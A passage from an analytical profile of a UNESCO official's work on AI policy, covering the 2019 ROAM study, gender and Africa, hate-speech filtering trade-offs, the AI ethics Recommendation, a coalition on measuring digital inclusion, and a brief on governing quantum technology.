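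Participants at the launch noted that most AI expertise lies in the private sector, according to Digital Watch's *Formulating policy options for big data and AI development* (2019). One audience member then complained that the session had not heard from the people who develop the tools. That person had arrived late, but none of the listed speakers came from a major AI company.

The study examines whether AI inevitably embodies sexism or could help overcome it. Men dominate AI development, datasets can discriminate against women, and voice assistants often have female personas. AI may also eliminate women's jobs, though training could prepare women for new ones. Hu wanted AI "as allies" in the pursuit of equality. The study's general options include testing algorithms for discrimination, narrowing the gender gap in access under independent monitoring, and ensuring gender equality in discussions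 of AI policy.

The study gives Africa its own chapter because the continent is one of UNESCO's two global priorities, along with gender equality. The chapter describes potential in Africa's people and technical development, but many governments have no AI policy. Speakers of smaller African languages may not benefit from speech recognition and translation, and foreign companies may extract African data without benefiting local people or properly respecting their privacy. Hu put the last point more strongly, warning that Africa could become "a victim" of the trade in its citizens' personal data.

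An African member of parliament in the audience asked for a right to local data stored in the United States, so that African researchers and companies could use it once they were ready. Vipra agreed and said that countries unable to store or regulate data today should keep the right to do so later. The options most relevant to Africa are reducing digital divides, ensuring linguistic and regional diversity in AI policy discussions, and raising awareness of who owns data and who benefits from it.

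### An example: removing hateful posts

According to the study's discussion of human rights, platforms use AI to remove content that incites hatred, discrimination or violence, but this has also blocked legitimate expression, and people have inadequate ways to challenge a removal. Hu said at the launch that the risk arises when there is no due process. The rest of this example, including the numbers, extends the study's reasoning to an imaginary platform and is not taken from the study.

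Suppose users publish a million posts a day, of which 1 per cent are hateful. A filter catches 90 per cent of the hateful posts and wrongly removes 1 per cent of the others. It deletes 9,000 hateful posts and 9,900 legitimate ones, so more than half of the removals are mistakes. The four-part test in UNESCO's 2016 study requires a restriction on speech to be necessary and proportionate. The test binds states, not private platforms, but a company that chose to follow it would need human reviewers and a quick appeals process.

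Openness would require the platform to publish its rules and the number of posts it removes, but neither would explain why the model deleted a particular post. The study's idea of auditing results is more useful here. Outsiders could submit an insult, a news report quoting it and a joke between friends, then compare what happens. Hughes had warned in Paris that AI is very poor at understanding cultural context, so such an audit would probably find mistakes.

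Access is partly a question of language. A filter trained mostly on English may miss hate speech in a smaller African language and delete harmless posts in it. More open data in that language could help, but the training examples would be people's own posts. Publishing them could reveal who wrote them, so better access might reduce privacy.

**Multi-stakeholder participation** would give users, civil society groups and outside experts a say in how the platform defines hate. The study proposes consultations on companies' terms of service. But participation can't replace the rights test, because a consultation can favour the majority, which may find a minority's language offensive or not care whether the filter interprets it correctly.

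The four principles cover most of what the platform should check, but they don't specify how many legitimate posts it may delete to remove one more hateful post. Its engineers have to decide that when they set the filter.

### Options that bind nobody

This lack of precision is the study's main weakness as a guide to policy. The study phrases every option for a particular group as something that group "can" do. A government could accept all of them without changing a law, and a company could publish an impact assessment and release the product anyway.

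Similar objections to voluntary rules came up before the launch. Hughes told UNESCO in 2018 that ethical frameworks for AI had to be enforceable. At UNESCO's AI conference in March 2019, Fabrizio Hochschild Drummond, a UN assistant secretary-general, criticised the preference for non-binding agreements. "We cannot rely on everyone to be good," he said, according to Speech Technology's *Participants at Global UNESCO Conference on Artificial Intelligence Urge Rights-based Governance*.

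The best defence of ROAM is that human rights law already exists. Alex Comninos of the research institute Research ICT Africa preferred ROAM to the fashionable talk of AI ethics for this reason. *AI needs human rights*, a paper from the think tank interface, makes the related argument that human rights standards have shaped domestic and international rules and are enforceable. One of its examples is *Roe v. Wade*, the US Supreme Court's 1973 abortion ruling. The court overturned it in 2022, so the example now also shows that courts can withdraw a protection.

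Shared norms are still valuable because they give governments with different laws a common vocabulary and give campaigners a standard to hold governments to. However, the legal argument mainly supports the rights principle in ROAM. No comparable body of law obliges a company to open its training data or consult outsiders, and human rights treaties bind states far more directly than companies. The study therefore adds least on rights, where the law is already strongest, and its other principles depend on governments choosing to legislate.

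At the launch, an academic in the audience raised a version of this problem, pointing out that facial recognition often reaches the police before any policy exists and that officers then blame the machine for their decisions. Hu replied that the harm from such products "can be irreversible". She called on governments to assess new products for their effects on human rights, and on companies to do so before they release a product or even develop it. She is right about the timing, but she did not explain who should stop a product that fails the assessment.

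She accepted that some surveillance is legitimate to protect society, provided it does not compromise rights and dignity. Comninos went further and suggested a moratorium on facial recognition. Meanwhile, UNESCO was preparing a more formal instrument, a recommendation on the ethics of AI.

### How UNESCO used the study

The documented uses of the study are by UNESCO itself. In an account, hosted by UNCTAD, of its 2019 work on the WSIS goals, UNESCO cites the study as the outline for its advocacy on AI and access to information.

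The most substantial follow-up is *Artificial Intelligence Needs Assessment Survey in Africa* (Sibal and Neupane, 2021), by two of the study's five authors. They set out to build on the study's recommendations by asking African countries about their laws, priorities and needs, and they thank Hu, among many colleagues, for feedback. Thirty-two countries replied, and 21 reported that AI was a priority in their national development plans. Twenty-two had laws on personal data, but only nine had measures against algorithmic bias. Six considered themselves able to deal with the ethical implications of AI.

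The answers also give reason to doubt Grobelnik's optimism about access. Twenty-two countries reported limited research facilities and serious staff shortages, and 16 had neither datasets for training AI nor the capacity to create them. The countries assessed themselves, and some may have had reason to stress their needs to an organisation that offers help. Still, the survey gave UNESCO something more specific to act on than the 2019 options did. Twenty-five countries wanted training for government officials, and 29 wanted it for parliamentarians. UNESCO later used the results in a paper on preparing African civil servants for AI.

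## Work for the Information for All Programme since 2021

In 2021, the year UNESCO published the African survey, Hu joined the secretariat of the Information for All Programme (IFAP). UNESCO's member states had created the programme twenty years earlier. Its chair, Pablo Medina Jiménez, explained its six priorities at the WSIS Forum in May 2024, in a session transcribed in Digital Watch's *Foster AI accessibility for building inclusive knowledge Societies* (2024):

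- information for development, meaning its use in solving development problems
- information literacy, the ability to find, judge, use and create information
- information preservation in libraries, archives and museums
- information ethics, including the legal and social effects of digital technology
- information accessibility, which includes whether people can afford it
- multilingualism in cyberspace

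A council of governments oversees the programme. Hu told a European conference in 2025 that the programme had six working groups with more than 100 experts, and 24 national committees set up by governments. That is about one committee for every eight member states.

The working groups run their own projects. The group on accessibility holds a yearly online conference on AI. The sixth, in September 2025, had more than 60 speakers and eight regional events, according to the *AI4IA Conference Report* (Souza Meyerholz and Klazar, 2025). One discussion was about a Danish proposal to regulate deepfakes through copyright law, which would restrict spreading deepfakes but not making them. The secretariat in Paris supports this network, organises sessions at UN meetings and publishes short policy papers called issue briefs.

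### Hu's talks on AI ethics

Hu's slides, *UNESCO’s humanistic approach to information ethics*, give the fullest outline of her public message on AI in this period. They are undated, but one slide is about generative AI, so she probably made them after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. They don't mention the coalition on digital inclusion that she helped to found in February 2024, which suggests they date from 2023 or early 2024, though she could have left it out of a short talk. In 2023 she also lectured in Malta. According to the abstract in the University of Malta's *Translating Principles to Actions*, she was to explain how countries can use the ROAM principles to benefit from digital technology and limit its risks. The abstract also mentions AI ethics and IFAP.

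In the slides, Hu asks which direction technologies should take. Her main answer is UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which member states adopted on 23 November 2021. Governments apply it voluntarily because it is not a treaty. She presents it in three layers, from general values to areas where governments can act.

| Layer | Contents |
|---|---|
| Four values | Human dignity, rights and freedoms; a flourishing environment; diversity and inclusiveness; peaceful, just and interconnected societies |
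| Ten principles | Proportionality and doing no harm; safety and security; fairness and non-discrimination; sustainability; privacy and data protection; human oversight; transparency and explainability; responsibility and accountability; awareness and literacy; multi-stakeholder and adaptive governance |
| Eleven policy areas | Ethical impact assessment; ethical governance; data policy; development and international cooperation; environment; gender; culture; education and research; communication and information; economy and labour; health and social well-being |

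UNESCO's Social and Human Sciences Sector, not Hu's, led the work on the Recommendation. Her biographies don't credit her with drafting it.

Her slide on generative AI puts a question mark after four of the ten principles: human oversight, responsibility, data privacy and transparency. These are sensible questions, because the principles predate ChatGPT by a year. But the slide does not answer them, so it would not help an official decide, for example, whether a chatbot's developer or its user is responsible for a false accusation.

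Her slide on "global AI divides" reuses the headings of the 2019 study but presents most of the problems as inequalities. Some concern rights, including free expression, privacy and participation in public life. Others concern access to data, research, education, staff, connectivity and hardware, or a say in how AI is governed. On gender, she repeats the study's concerns about male-dominated AI development and discriminatory data, and adds deepfake videos. For Africa, she cites weak governance and shortages of capacity and infrastructure.

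Besides the Recommendation, the remedies in the slides are training and country assessments that use UNESCO's Internet indicators. A free online course for judges is available in seven languages. Its six modules cover how courts can use AI in administrative work to improve access to justice, and how judges should deal with bias, discrimination and the legal problems that AI raises. Another slide lists skills that civil servants need, including spotting problems, planning ahead, data governance and managing digital projects.

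Training judges is the most practical of these ideas and might have prevented the Brazilian court orders that blocked WhatsApp. But it can't do much about the divides in hardware or research funding, and the slides offer little on those.

Hu described the AI divide more urgently when she moderated the WSIS Forum session in May 2024, saying that AI had become "a new emerging digital divide" before the world had closed the one created by the Internet. Fabio Senne of Cetic.br presented survey evidence that access alone was not enough. Among Brazilians aged 11 to 17, 40 per cent agreed that the first result of an online search is the best one, and 51 per cent believed that everyone who searches finds the same content.

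Amanda Leal of the Future Society, a non-profit working on AI governance, then asked how civil society could gain more influence in a field with many industry lobbyists. Senne's colleague Alexandre Barbosa pointed to Brazil's multi-stakeholder committee. Hu proposed more joint research and policy briefs for member states, and invited people to IFAP's conference and the new coalition's meetings. These would give civil society more places to speak but not necessarily more influence, since companies could still lobby governments directly.

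### A coalition to measure digital inclusion

IFAP and the Global Digital Inclusion Partnership (GDIP), a group that works for affordable and useful Internet access, founded the Dynamic Coalition on Measuring Digital Inclusion in February 2024. Dynamic coalitions are self-organised groups that work on one subject between the annual meetings of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF). Hu coordinates the coalition with Sonja Jorge of GDIP, according to the IGF's *Dynamic Coalition on Measuring Digital Inclusion*. Other members include Cetic.br, the library federation IFLA, the ITU and a United Nations University group on electronic government. The World Congress on Justice with Children credits Hu with initiating the coalition. She may well have done so, but she calls GDIP a co-founder.

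The coalition promotes better data on who is excluded from digital life, particularly women and girls, and wants governments to base policy on that evidence. It introduced itself in June at EuroDIG's *UNESCO IFAP Session* (2024). By May 2025 Hu counted more than 60 members, though she also said "more than 52" had subscribed online. The coalition had held a webinar on gender policy with GDIP, run sessions at several Internet governance meetings, and was working on issue briefs about quantum technology and libraries.

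The coalition's output doesn't quite match its name. Medina Jiménez had announced that it would lead efforts to develop "comprehensive metrics for digital inclusion", but neither brief is a metric. A lack of funding may be part of the reason. At the IGF in June 2025, where Hu spoke for the coalition, another speaker said dynamic coalitions depend on volunteers and have no lasting funding, according to Digital Watch's *IGF Intersessional Work Session* (2025).

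The library brief, written with IFLA, advises policymakers to use the libraries they already have and makes recommendations in six areas, including affordable access and AI. Maria De Brasdefer of IFLA described one of its cases, a rural library in South Africa that worked with the local government and a small-business agency to help farmers. The farmers received several hectares of land to use and a training course designed by the library. The library still gives their cooperative free use of meeting space and computers.

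### The countries with the least data

De Brasdefer was speaking online on 12 May 2025 to a EuroDIG session that Hu moderated in Strasbourg. The transcript, EuroDIG's *Exploring Frontier technologies for harnessing digital public good and advancing Digital Inclusion* (2025), is automatic, so quotations may not be exact. Hu said nobody could tackle digital exclusion alone and asked members to suggest subjects for new research.

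Morten Meyerhoff Nielsen of the United Nations University told the session that many surveys ask once a year whether someone has used the Internet in the past 12 months, so a woman who borrowed a phone once counts the same as an office worker who is online all day. He argued that policymakers need results by district, sex, age, income, education and sometimes language to know whom to help. Yet the data are weakest in the countries with the most exclusion and better in rich countries, where the problem is smaller.

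Nielsen's remedy was to use existing records. More than 150 countries require proof of identity for a mobile or Internet subscription. A government could link its population and address registers to anonymised subscription data, then map where people are offline. Telecoms companies could add data on the kinds of service people use, such as banking or shopping.

Hu praised the "nuanced approach" and said that without it governments could not design policies to connect women, girls and minorities. She is right that national averages hide the people who most need help. But nobody in the session discussed the risk to privacy. UNESCO's 2016 study had opposed compulsory real-name registration except in narrow circumstances, and Nielsen's method depends on such registration. A record of someone's address, age, sex and online habits may also identify that person even after the name is removed. The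 method could also miss excluded people, such as a woman whose phone is registered to her husband. A more frequent survey with better questions would be safer, though slower and more expensive.

Nielsen added that people who are online may still not understand what they need to do on a government website, and called for plain language and consistent design. Lenovo and Motorola presented their work adding endangered languages such as Cherokee to their phones' menus. The largest dictionary of Ladin, a language spoken in northern Italy, had 15,000 words, and the translators produced more than 200,000 words of Ladin text for the phones.

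At the end of the session, Esteban Sanz of the European Commission asked what the UN's coming review of the WSIS process should say, in short and clear language, about inclusion and new technologies. Hu named multilingualism. None of the panellists added anything, so they missed the chance Sanz was offering them to contribute to the negotiations.

### The brief on quantum technology

Quantum technologies control matter at the scale of atoms to compute, communicate or measure in ways that ordinary devices cannot. In April 2025, UNESCO published *Human Rights Centered Global Governance of Quantum Technologies*, which applies human rights to these technologies and is the first in IFAP's series of issue briefs. It followed a workshop at the 2024 WSIS Forum where, according to Digital Watch's *Pioneering Responsible Global Governance for Quantum Technologies*, Shamira Ahmed of the European University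 Institute introduced plans for a joint policy brief.

The credits list Ahmed and Constance de Leusse of Sciences Po as authors, and Hu and Guilherme Canela, the secretary of IFAP, as "editorial coordinators". In 2024 the World Congress biography called Hu co-author of an "ongoing study" on the responsible governance of quantum technologies, which was most likely the same project under an earlier title. Her role may have changed, or the biography may have overstated it, but the published credits are better evidence. The biography on ICEGOV's 2026 conference site doesn't mention a quantum study.

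Ahmed and de Leusse begin their case for human rights with encryption. A powerful enough quantum computer could break the methods that now protect most data sent over the Internet, exposing medical records, bank transfers and journalists' sources. People who fear surveillance also speak less freely. But quantum communication could protect messages better.

The other risks concern who benefits from quantum computing. Governments had announced $42 billion of investment by 2023, more than a third of it from China, and a small group of countries leads most international cooperation. The paper warns of a "quantum divide" in addition to the digital one. It also cites a survey in which 79 per cent of quantum companies had no women in senior roles and only one in 54 job applicants was female. Combining quantum computing with AI could add to these inequalities, and existing AI rules may not cover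 the combination.

They accept that there is a lot of hype and that most applications are not ready for commercial use. Their argument for acting early is that governments responded late to AI and can still shape quantum technology before its inequalities become fixed. The main recommendations are:

- Governments should align flexible regulation with human rights law and extend investment in electricity, computing and connectivity to poorer countries.
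- Companies should share resources and support start-ups and under-represented groups.
- Universities should teach the human rights side of the subject, and employers should audit their hiring and collect data on gender.
- UNESCO should develop tools such as readiness assessments and bring the different groups together, using existing meetings such as the IGF where possible.

The recommendations leave out the brief's strongest argument, which is for encryption that can resist quantum computers. The introduction calls for this encryption, but none of the actions for governments or companies includes adopting it. At a WSIS Forum session on the brief, which Hu moderated on 8 July 2025, the journalist Elodie Vialle explained why the risk from quantum computers is the most urgent. Someone can store encrypted messages today and read them once the technology is good enough, so a source who speaks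 to a reporter now could be exposed years later.

Other objections at that session, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Human Rights-Centered Global Governance of Quantum Technologies* (2025), concerned what governance would add. Pieter Vermaas, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, liked the call for dialogue but wanted countries to go further and develop quantum technology together. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a retired professor, asked how "quantum governance" related to Internet and AI governance. De Leusse replied that the technologies differ but governments, companies and engineers should work together on all of them.

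Canela argued that there is "no innovation without human rights", because the international system built on those rights let scientists and ideas circulate. This goes too far, since the Soviet Union launched the first satellite while denying its citizens many of these rights. The case for protecting privacy doesn't depend on whether it speeds up research.

Hu's own conclusion was more modest. She said there was no need to start over, because the Universal Declaration of Human Rights still applies to new technologies. She wanted officials to receive regular training on AI, quantum technology, neuroscience and inventions not yet named, so that policy would stop lagging behind. She also suggested that the WSIS review consider Vermaas's idea of international research centres.

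Her last documented public remarks on these subjects are from that session. ICEGOV's 2026 page still lists her as part of the IFAP secretariat but shows no talk by her. In June 2026 the programme held a panel in Paris on access to information and culture for people with disabilities. *UNESCO forum highlights accessibility and cultural rights for visually impaired people* (Zhang, 2026) reports speeches by Canela and Mariya Gabriel and does not mention Hu.
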